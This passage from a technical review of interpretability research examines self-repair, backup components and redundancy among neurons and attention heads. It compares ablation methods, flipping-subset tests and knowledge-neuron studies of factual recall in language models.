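The test covered 81 later components, mostly neurons, whose write vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" or "fake". The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays might not hold for components chosen another way.

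A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B that promotes "wrong" shows the pattern. It counteracts whichever verdict the core neurons promote, so it supports the correct verdict only when they promote the incorrect one. Averaged over true and false statements, it contributed −1.07 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +0.54 at a dose of −1, which reverses the core neurons' signal. At a dose of 0, which removes that signal, the fitted line gives −0.22, so the neuron still opposes the correct verdict slightly.

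A large enough intervention can create the appearance of a rescue. A counterweight with *own* = −0.4 and *γ* = −0.4 contributes −0.8 in the intact model and −0.4 once the signal is gone. If the response stayed linear, a zero ablation equivalent to a dose of −3 would raise the contribution to +0.8, and the counterweight would look like a backup. In the real models, the response flattened beyond a dose of −1, so the overshoot would be smaller.

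To check the shape of the response, the researchers fitted lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is evidence against a response that starts only when the damage passes some threshold. However, a quadratic curve cut the squared prediction error by a factor of six, so the response may not be exactly linear.

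LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because deleting an activation tends to shorten the residual stream, while replacing it with its value on the opposite prompt does not.

The researchers then applied doses to two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Two heads hardly responded. The other opposing head, which reads from the copy-suppression head, followed a curve, but its response became nearly linear when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head.

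### Removing a circuit to find its backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, keep the older picture of dormant backups and offer a way to find them. The researcher supplies a primary set of components, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other component as follows:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
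2. Remove the primary set, ablate the candidate as well, and measure the size of the further change.
3. Subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 2.

The size is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. With only two possible answers, this equals *p* × (1 − *p*) × *c*², where *p* is the probability of one answer and *c* is the change in the margin. In the landmark example, with A as the primary set, C changes the margin by 1.0 whether or not A is present, so its score is zero. E changes the margin by 0 when A is present and by 0.8 when A is removed, so its score is 0.10. The method therefore distinguishes a neuron that already contributed before the damage from one that starts contributing after it.

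GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, and eight of them are documented backups. Gong and colleagues report how well the method ranks these eight above the others, not how many it finds. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Some other heads were still mixed in with the backups near the top of the ranking. Average precision was 0.56, and it would be 1 if all eight backups came first.

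The result depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Using these as the primary set reduced the 94% to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Freezing the LayerNorm divisors raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling did not create the signal.

A freezing test showed that the selected heads do some of the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the eight documented backups at their intact outputs lowered it by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so some of the repair happens outside the documented eight.

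Agreement with the documented list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose those heads for their effect after the same removal. Gong and colleagues also compared the scores with separately measured repair in 12 other tests. The scores and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

### Where the two accounts conflict

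Gong and colleagues describe removal as activating dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues say that the responding components already oppose the core signal in the intact model, and that removal only releases this opposition. For the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the measurements don't fully support either description. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together directly added 0.57 to the margin before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards, so as a group they already supported the answer in the intact model, rather than being dormant or opposing it.

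The negative slopes don't contradict this. A negative slope shows that a component contributes more when the core contributes less, but not that its contribution started below zero. The third name mover, which Ahmad and colleagues left out of the core, also has a negative slope, although it is one of the heads that push hardest for the right name. One neuron in Mistral has a contribution of 0.095 at a dose of 0 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution in the intact model is 0.002. This neuron counts as a counterweight by their definition, although it looks just like a dormant backup.

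Conditional co-ablation has the opposite bias because its score ignores the sign of an effect. If removing A changes a neuron's effect from −0.8 to 0, the neuron scores below zero because its effect has shrunk. It then ranks near the bottom, although it repairs as much as E does.

| Later neuron | With A | Without A | Repair | Loss if frozen | Co-ablation score | Margin if removed while A is intact |
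|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | Unchanged |
| Released opponent | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.10 | Rises by 0.8 |

Neither comparing total with direct effects nor freezing can distinguish these two neurons. A better experiment would scale the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small from 1 to 0 in small steps, with the LayerNorm divisors frozen, and record each later head's contribution at every step. It would also remove each later head from the intact model. A head that opposes the answer would start with a negative contribution, and removing it would raise the margin. A dormant backup would start with a contribution of zero, and the small steps would show whether it responds gradually or only past a threshold.

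The evidence so far favours a gradual response. The backup heads contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, which fits the roughly straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. The starting contribution is probably positive for some components and negative for others, since the copy-suppression head clearly opposes the answer and the backup heads as a group support it.

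Freezing could also show whether the six Llama neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" repair one another. If removing an earlier neuron had the same effect whether or not the later ones were held at their activations from the intact model, the neurons would be redundant without repairing one another.

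## Testing how much of a group is needed

Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons with one experiment, in which they remove the whole group and the model's answer changes. This shows that the group matters, but not whether every neuron in it was needed or whether removing a different group would also have changed the answer.

### The Lion King neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, recently gave Qwen3-32B a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons that they had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

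Yavuz calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control, but notes that Goodfire's public write-up doesn't explain why the group has 18 neurons, what the researchers replaced the activations with, or what happens when they remove only part of the group.

The experiment illustrates *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire researcher Cammarata (2026), who presents its main idea as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are readable building blocks, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them. Many researchers had given up on neurons because of examples like one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what became a standard example of it,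 a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

On this account, most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and extended to related ones, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to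 the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Even if Cammarata is right, a model can have readable neurons and still use a great many of them for one answer. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when the same rise in loss was allowed. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. *Returning to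 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact.

### A procedure for testing a group

Yavuz wanted to know how much of a group like Goodfire's is necessary, and tested this on groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. The method works for any group of about that size:

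1. Measure the margin *m*₀ on the unmodified model.
2. Choose candidate neurons, including some that look weak alone.
3. Intervene on every subset *S* of the candidates and record how far the margin falls, Δ(*S*) = *m*₀ − *m*(*S*). The answer flips if Δ(*S*) is greater than *m*₀.
4. List the minimal flipping subsets, which are those that contain no smaller flipping subset.
5. Look for disjoint pairs among them, meaning two flipping subsets with no neuron in common.
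6. Keep the group fixed and repeat the intervention on rephrasings of the question and on other questions.

The second step is hard to do well because scoring neurons one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Yavuz first ranks neurons with a gradient estimate, then measures the effects of single neurons directly. The group consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects plus the next six by the estimate. This brings in some neurons that are weak alone, but the estimate also scores neurons one at a time, so the group can still leave out those that work only together.

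For the third step, Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons, since there are 2¹² = 4,096 (counting the empty one). Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, which would take much longer to test in a model as large as Qwen3-32B. A group of 30 neurons has more than a billion subsets, so a researcher would have to test a sample.

In the landmark example, A (Eiffel Tower), C (Paris monuments) and D (French culture) add 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the margin is 1.5. The minimal flipping subsets are A and C, A and D, and C and D. Any two of these pairs share a neuron, so no two flipping subsets are disjoint.

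Disjoint flipping subsets tend to indicate a lack of redundancy. When the three neurons act as an OR gate, the group is as redundant as possible, but the only minimal flipping subset is all three neurons, so no two flipping subsets are disjoint. When they act as an AND gate, each neuron is a flipping subset by itself, which gives three disjoint flipping subsets in a group with no redundancy.

Disjoint flipping subsets do show that the answer doesn't depend on only one set of neurons. In the last case, one researcher could remove A and conclude that the answer depends on an Eiffel Tower neuron, while another could remove D and conclude that it depends on a French culture neuron. Their experiments would be correct, but each description would leave out the other neuron.

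A researcher can test for redundancy directly by finding which subsets are enough to keep the answer when the other candidates are removed. The same 4,096 measurements cover this, because keeping a subset is the same as removing the rest of the group.

### A group that passed most of the tests

Yavuz's first study tested 12 capital-city neurons from layers 14 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Zeroing the neurons lowered the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

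The group looked convincing before that second result. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect on the margin. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive, and no pair's joint effect differed noticeably from the sum of its separate effects. Subsets of the group ranked in nearly the same order of strength on rephrased questions, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

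This success on new questions could have been a warning that the neurons did not carry information about Paris, since neurons that did should have mattered less on a question about another capital. The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. The neurons' activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions.

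The random-neuron control shows whether removing any 12 neurons harms performance as much as removing the selected ones, but it can't show what the selected neurons contribute. The replacement control, which Yavuz calls a content-matched control, replaces the selected neurons' activations with those from a comparable question. This keeps whatever the two questions have in common and removes only what is specific to the original question. A group that supports every answer in the same way will therefore pass the random-neuron control but fail the replacement control.

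The group also didn't contain a flipping subset. None of the 4,096 interventions removed even half of the margin, so Yavuz used a weaker criterion and looked for minimal subsets with at least half of the whole group's effect. Each question had between 15 and 306 of these, and eight of the ten questions had disjoint pairs. A group can therefore have many alternative subsets even when it shows no sign of question-specific content.

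### From Scar to Simba

The second study is closer to the Lion King experiment. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to first identify the main character, Simba, who is the "bridge", and then identify who killed Simba's father. In another question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, the bridge is "France" and the answer is "Paris".

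The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. All three could answer nearly every step separately, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their usual mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. For each model, the neuron experiments used 10 or 11 questions that it had answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 over the bridge.

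For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz made this replacement only at the last token of the prompt.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
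| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Typical fall in the margin on the group's own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Typical fall on a different question | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model ranks the bridge above the answer. That doesn't always change the generated text in the expected way, so Yavuz also had the models generate answers. The text began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 cases. On the Eiffel Tower question, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "France" instead of "Paris". When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, it wrote "Liverpool, England", which begins with the bridge but still contains the right answer.

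Flipping an answer rarely took all 12 changes. Among the 28 questions with a flipped answer, one neuron was enough for eight, and only two required more than six. The Lion King question took four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. The margin fell smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, though the choice of neurons also mattered.

Yavuz let Qwen3-1.7B write out its answer to the Lion King question for four different four-neuron subsets. All four produced "Simba", but they all included the same two neurons. A smallest flipping subset of four therefore doesn't mean that any four neurons would work, or that the four are easy to replace.

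The neurons' effects were close to additive. The sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down to about 80% to allow for the slight saturation mentioned earlier, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects.

### What the patch carried over

The evidence is mixed on whether the 12 neurons carried "Simba" from one question to the other. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, so it pushed the models towards the bridge. For comparison, Yavuz chose a second group of 12 neurons for each question by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing these typically raised the bridge's logit by 2.7 and lowered the answer's by 5.4, so it worked more by weakening the right answer.

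But the first group also had a large effect when its new activations came from a two-step question unrelated to the bridge. This typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, about half as much as the matching patch. Part of the Scar-to-Simba shift therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", after which the model makes a mistake it tends to make anyway, so Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

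The group did better in tests on other questions than it had in the first study. Its effect carried over to rephrasings of the original question, where the rank correlations between subsets were 0.97 or 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on a different question when patched from that question's own first step, so they were tied to the content of the original question rather than being neurons that any two-step question depends on.

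The two studies show why researchers have to test a group of neurons on both rephrasings and unrelated questions. A group specific to one fact should work on rephrasings and fail on unrelated questions. The capital-city neurons worked on both, which suggests a general role. A group that works on neither was probably fitted to the wording of one prompt.

### Alternatives and confidence

Disjoint flipping subsets were much more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz pooled the 28 flipped questions from all three models and found disjoint flipping subsets in 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but in only four of the 13 with a margin of at least 4. In four other cases, even the full group couldn't flip the answer, and all of these had margins of at least 4.6.

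Part of this follows from arithmetic. Each of two disjoint flipping subsets must lower the margin by more than *m*₀, so if their effects add up, together they must lower it by more than 2 × *m*₀. In the landmark example, that is more than 3.0, but A, C and D together lower the margin by exactly 3.0. The sizes of the individual contributions matter too. If the margin were only 1.3, A and D would still flip the answer together, but C could not flip it alone. With a margin of 0.9, A and C could each flip it alone.

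The measured combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which makes it somewhat easier to find disjoint subsets that each remove the whole margin. Two such subsets can exist even if patching both together removes less than twice the margin.

The pattern is only suggestive. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The questions with small margins also differ from the others in subject. Qwen3-1.7B had the fewest disjoint subsets and also the largest margins on the questions that all three models shared. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin and didn't check what text the models would write.

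Both studies have other limits. "Minimal" means minimal among 12 selected neurons, and neurons outside those 12 might have flipped the answer with fewer changes. A model with no disjoint flipping subsets among the 12 could have many elsewhere. Each group was compared with only one random group, and neither study changed anything at earlier tokens, where much of the lookup for a fact may already have happened. In the second study, low numerical precision caused errors of up to 0.5 in the logits, which could hide small interactions between neurons. The models were far smaller than Qwen3-32B, which didn't fit in the available memory, so the results don't show how many of Goodfire's 18 neurons were necessary.

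### Whether a circuit is unique

A model may have several circuits for the same task, although researchers often speak of "the circuit". Disjoint subsets on one prompt are a simple case of this. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are unique in small networks, where they could list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar result in large language models, describing different sparse circuits that are all faithful on the same task, including a very sparse one with no indispensable connection.

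Two circuits can differ because a model has separate ways to do a task, or because they share the same important parts but include different optional ones. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the second situation in a simple copying task. A model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They kept the task the same but used common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others. They searched for circuits three times under each of five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

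The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. This does not show that the models copy rare tokens in a special way, because the connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition gave different circuits.

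Makou and colleagues attribute this to the search, which removes one connection at a time and so has the instability that Chen and colleagues described for OR gates. A small difference between prompts may determine which of several interchangeable connections the search keeps. Redundancy in the model therefore makes the circuits differ, even though the model is doing the same thing each time.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six networks, direct ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components. The tests correctly showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in what they did as well as in how they looked.

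A lenient test can also hide how much a circuit leaves out. If a circuit includes only one of an attention head's many outgoing connections, a lenient test keeps all of them in place, while a strict test keeps only the selected one. The lenient test overstated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An experiment on a group of neurons can mislead in the same way if it leaves unselected neurons intact and the researcher attributes the result to the selected ones.

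These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. At the level of neurons, circuits vary far more from one example to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, such as addition and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. They then built a circuit for the task from the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

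The task circuit typically covered 78% to 89% of an example's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, depending on the scoring method, but only about 4% when the units were neurons. If neurons had been picked at random, almost none would have appeared in half of the circuits, so even this small overlap reflects something about the task. Removing the shared neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones from the rest of the model, although it had little effect on some tasks.

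Circuits made of larger units were much less specific to their tasks than neuron circuits. Removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy only slightly more than removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for a method based on integrated gradients and 5.4 points for RelP. These circuits contained mostly the same MLP layers, which the model seems to need for everything. With neuron circuits, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task far more than removing another task's circuit.

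Li and Subramani conclude that whole layers are too coarse to isolate a task and that neurons are too fine to describe one in general. But neuron circuits may overlap little because different examples involve different facts, or because interchangeable neurons rank differently from one example to the next. Yavuz's results give some support to the first explanation, since groups of neurons kept working on rephrasings of their original question but had little effect on other questions.

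The scoring method also made a large difference. When Li and Subramani applied the two methods to the same task, only 23% of the heads and MLP layers in either circuit were in both, and only 16% of the neurons. With the integrated-gradients method alone, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Changing the method could therefore change a circuit more than changing the task, so agreement between repeated runs of one method is weak evidence that it has found the only important units.

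### When no single part can flip the answer

The gap between single and joint removals can be clearer in groups of attention heads than in Yavuz's small groups of neurons. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave models that answer questions about images pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. To answer "red", the model has to use stored knowledge rather than the colour shown. The experiments used only images for which the model answered this question correctly and also named the colour shown when asked for that instead.

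In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, the researchers found 21 heads that help the model answer from its knowledge. Setting all 21 to zero made the model answer with the colour in the image instead in 145 of 212 cases (68.4%). In 124 of those 145 (85.5%), the answer stayed the same whichever single head was removed. Removing the most effective single head switched only 9.4% of the 212 answers. When the question was about the colour in the image, removing all 21 heads changed only 2.4% of the answers, so the intervention wasn't simply damaging the model's ability to name colours.

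The 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma was much less redundant than Qwen-VL. It had eight such heads, and removing them all flipped 95.9% of the answers. For 35.3% of those flipped answers, removing any single head was not enough, but one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect. Testing heads one at a time would have revealed most of the effect in PaliGemma but missed most of it in Qwen-VL.

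Even where removing a single head didn't change the answer, it lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Lietzow and colleagues therefore describe the heads as making separate partial contributions, like A, C and D. If no single removal changes an answer, changing it might require removing two heads or nearly all 21. Testing every subset would take about two million interventions per image, but there are only 210 pairs. Testing those would show whether removing two heads is enough to change most of these answers.

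### Reporting a group intervention

Yavuz recommends that a report include the clean margin, a content-matched control alongside the random one, and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to produce the change. The other studies suggest some further details. A sound report should state:

- how the researchers selected the group, how they chose its size, and which prompts they used;
- which token positions they changed and what they replaced the activations with;
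- the margin before and after the intervention, and what the model then wrote;
- the effects of random neurons from the same layers, and of activations from comparable questions;
- the smallest flipping subsets they found, whether any are disjoint, and whether they tested all subsets or a sample;
- how much of the behaviour remains when only the group is kept, and when only the group is removed;
- the effect of the same group on rephrasings and on other questions;
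- whether another selection method, or another run of the same one, finds the same neurons.

A report on A, C and D would start with the margin of 1.5 between "Paris" and "London" on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Giving all three neurons their activations from a prompt about Big Ben, where they are inactive, lowers the margin to −1.5 and flips the answer. Replacing the activations of any two of them is enough to flip the answer, but replacing only one is not, so any two subsets that flip it share a neuron. When all three get their activations from a Louvre prompt, where only A is inactive, the margin falls to 0.3 and the answer stays "Paris".

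The report would also include the Louvre prompt. If B (Louvre) contributes 1.2 on that prompt and C and D contribute as before, the margin is again 1.5. Setting A, C and D to zero lowers the margin to −0.3, so the model answers "London" for the Louvre as well. Calling the group "the Eiffel Tower neurons" would be misleading, since two of its three members also contribute to the answer for other Paris landmarks.

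## What neuron-level studies of factual recall found

The landmark neurons are an invented example, but several teams have looked for real neurons involved in recalling similar facts, such as the capital of Ireland or Michael Jordan's sport. Their results seem to disagree. One team found that a single neuron is often enough to make a model recall facts about a famous person or city. Another team switched off 3,000 neurons for one kind of fact, and the model still got some of those facts right.

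Some of this comes from confusing spread with redundancy. If a model needs all ten neurons behind an answer, as in an AND gate, the fact is spread out but not redundant. A long list of contributing neurons is evidence of spread but not of redundancy.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron that expresses a particular fact. They studied BERT-base, an older model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", using the words on both sides of the blank.

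Their data covered 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, averaging almost nine wordings per kind. For each wording, they used integrated gradients with 20 steps to score each neuron at the position of the missing word by its effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score, then dropped those that didn't recur across most wordings of the fact. This second step should remove neurons that respond to the grammar of a particular wording.

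This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland had two neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none. The count is low partly because the researchers adjusted the recurrence rule until each kind of fact had between two and five neurons on average.

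Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by just 1.5%. The scores therefore identify neurons that affect the answer, but about 71% of the original probability remains when they are zeroed. Lower-scoring neurons, other token positions or attention heads could account for this, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

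The scoring method is also badly suited to finding redundancy. Dai and colleagues move only one neuron at a time along the path, so redundant neurons can get low scores, just as removing one of them alone can have little effect. In the saturating version of the landmark example, A (Eiffel Tower), C (Paris monuments) and D (French culture) would all be missing from the list.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

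Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for knowledge neurons that can stand in for one another. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted connections into AND and OR gates.) They call a set of neurons degenerate, a term from biology, if it meets two conditions:

- Suppressing any part of the set lowers the probability of the right answer by no more than a small threshold.
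- Suppressing the whole set lowers it by more than a large threshold.

The researchers distinguish this degeneracy from redundancy. Deleting a duplicate neuron would have no effect, but two degenerate neurons may both store one fact while each also stores others. Deleting one might leave the model able to recall the capital of Tanzania but impair its recall of another fact. This report defines redundancy one prompt at a time, so such neurons still count as redundant on the Tanzania prompt, though not for the model as a whole.

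Chen and colleagues considered only pairs of neurons to avoid testing every subset. They first suppressed each knowledge neuron alone and kept those where this had little effect. Then they suppressed every pair of the remaining neurons and kept the pairs where suppressing both had a large effect. For ten neurons, this takes at most 55 experiments instead of 1,023.

They found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, using English and Chinese facts. They also found them in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so a multilingual model storing each fact once per language can't be the only reason the pairs exist.

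However, a pair can pass this test even if neither neuron can produce the answer alone. In the original landmark example, the model still answers "Paris" when either A or C is removed, but not when both are. If harm means losing the answer, A and C are a degenerate pair. But neither is a complete copy of the fact, because each outweighs "London" only in combination with D.

The researchers also used the pairs to check facts, judging a statement true if the neurons were active enough on it. On English facts, multilingual BERT got an F1 score of 0.54 with this method (F1 combines precision and recall, and is at most 1), compared with 0.36 when they used the model directly. Their largest reported improvement, 167,150%, was from a baseline of 0.0004. These results suggest that the activations carry information about truth, but not that one neuron can replace another.

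### When any one set is enough

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the same group's second study, drops the restriction to pairs and uses a stricter definition. A fact has several sets of neurons, each of any size. Any one set alone must give the right answer nearly the same probability as all the sets together, and suppressing every set must make that probability collapse. With three sets, for example, the model should still recall the fact when any two are suppressed.

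To find the sets, the researchers measure how strongly knowledge neurons are connected. The distance between two neurons in adjacent layers is one divided by the size of the weight between them. For neurons further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. The researchers then raise a distance threshold from zero and join neurons closer than the threshold. A cluster that forms at a threshold of 2 and gains its next neuron at 9 has persisted for 7. They keep the most persistent clusters, then discard those that can't produce the answer alone.

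The distance depends on whether one neuron feeds another, so a cluster is more like a chain than a group of convergent neurons. Two neurons in the same layer would have no direct connection, even if their write vectors were identical.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B on facts that change over time, such as the dominant variant of COVID-19. These are representative results for GPT-2:

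| Number of sets | Average fall in probability, some sets suppressed | Fall in probability, all sets suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |
| Overall average | 9.3% | 55.6% |

When the researchers instead grouped neurons with k-means, a standard clustering method, suppressing some of the groups did almost as much damage as suppressing all of them (34% against 39%). With the pairs from their own 2023 method, suppressing part of a pair in GPT-2 raised the probability by 0.8%, and suppressing the whole pair lowered it by only 0.9%. By this measure, the earlier pairs hardly mattered, which weakens the first study's evidence.

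The newer sets look much more like real alternatives, but the figures could also come from sets whose contributions simply add, with neither set responding to the loss of the other. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to one alternative by a logit margin of 5, and each of two sets adds 2.6 to that margin. Losing one set lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.3% to 91.7%, a relative fall of 7.7%. Losing both lowers it to 45.0%, a relative fall of 54.7%. These are close to the measured values for two sets.

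This explanation works only if the model is very confident. If the right answer starts with a low probability, losing each set multiplies that probability by roughly the same factor, so two falls of 7.9% would combine to about 15%. A measured fall of 53% would then be good evidence that each set can compensate for the loss of the other. Measuring margins instead of probabilities would show which explanation is right.

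Even with every set suppressed, GPT-2 kept an average of 44% of the original probability, so the sets don't include everything that supports the fact. Suppressing or boosting these neurons had larger effects in LLaMA2-7B than in GPT-2. The researchers also conclude from this that degeneracy increases with a model's complexity, but comparing two models that differ in much more than size can't establish a trend.

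### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In its athlete study, Google DeepMind took up the harder question of how the neurons work together to produce the fact. Each prompt gave one example about golf, followed by an athlete whose sport the model had to name. Golf wasn't one of the three possible answers, so the example wouldn't favour any of them. Google DeepMind chose Pythia-2.8B because it was the smallest model that did this task well.

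The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They used this threshold to reduce the number of answers that were right by chance, but some probably remained. If the model had picked a sport at random for 1,000 athletes, about 333 of its answers would have been right.

For two-token names, the lookup can be reduced to a much smaller model. It adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, passes the sum through MLP layers 2 to 6, and reads off the sport with a probe. It produced the right sport for 86% of the athletes, but its five layers still contain about 50,000 neurons.

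Google DeepMind first tested the hypothesis that these neurons work purely in parallel, like A, C and D. Under this hypothesis, each neuron responds to one or more full names and writes all the facts the model stores about those people. All three predictions that the researchers tested failed.

If the neurons work in parallel, the MLP layers shouldn't depend on one another's outputs. To test this, the researchers replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, but left unchanged what it passes to the attention heads that extract the sport. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut the paths from layer 2. This doesn't quite rule out parallel lookup, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change.

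The second prediction was that a neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew:

- his sport and his league;
- the state where he went to college;
- the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics;
- the team he played for and the team he owned;
- his shirt number and a film he starred in.

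Researchers replaced each neuron's activation at "Jordan" with its average over all the athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each fact. Across neurons, the effects on any two facts were very weakly correlated, except for a moderate correlation between the draft in 1984 and the Olympics in 1992, perhaps because both answers are years. Different facts about Jordan therefore seem to depend on different neurons, although self-repair could distort a test that removes neurons one at a time.

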